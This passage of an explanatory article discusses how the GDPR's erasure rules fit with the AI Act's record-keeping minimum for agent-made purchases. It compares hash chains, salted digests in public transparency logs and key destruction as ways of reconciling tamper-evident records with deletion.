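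The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't override privacy law. It applies "unless provided otherwise", with data-protection law as the main example. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the AI amendments, but the GDPR changes were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Firms designing their records now have to work with the existing privacy rules.

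Tamper-evident records make erasure awkward because they are designed to reveal deletions. In a hash chain like Sahu's, the firm could delete line 2 and keep only its digest. Line 3 would still contain a matching digest, so a checker could see that exactly one line was missing and that nobody had replaced it. But the checker could no longer verify the signature on line 2 or learn what the line contained. A deletion at the buyer's request would look the same as the removal of an incriminating order, unless the firm also kept a signed note of when and why it deleted the line.

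A public transparency log is worse because nobody can remove an entry. The best precaution is to keep personal data out of it and register only a digest made from the record and a long random value. If the firm later destroys both the record and the random value, nobody can feasibly connect the digest with her. If anyone keeps a copy of either, it may still be possible to link the digest to her, and a regulator could well treat it as personal data.

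Encryption offers a similar solution. If the buyer in Figuera's scheme destroys her private key, nobody can read her receipts in the public log any more. She also loses her own evidence, so she should first be fairly sure no dispute is coming.

The firm should therefore keep different records from the same order for different lengths of time. It could delete most of the chat after a few months and keep the permission, the order and the payment until claims expire. The saved product page contains hardly any personal data, so the firm could keep it for years with little objection under the GDPR.
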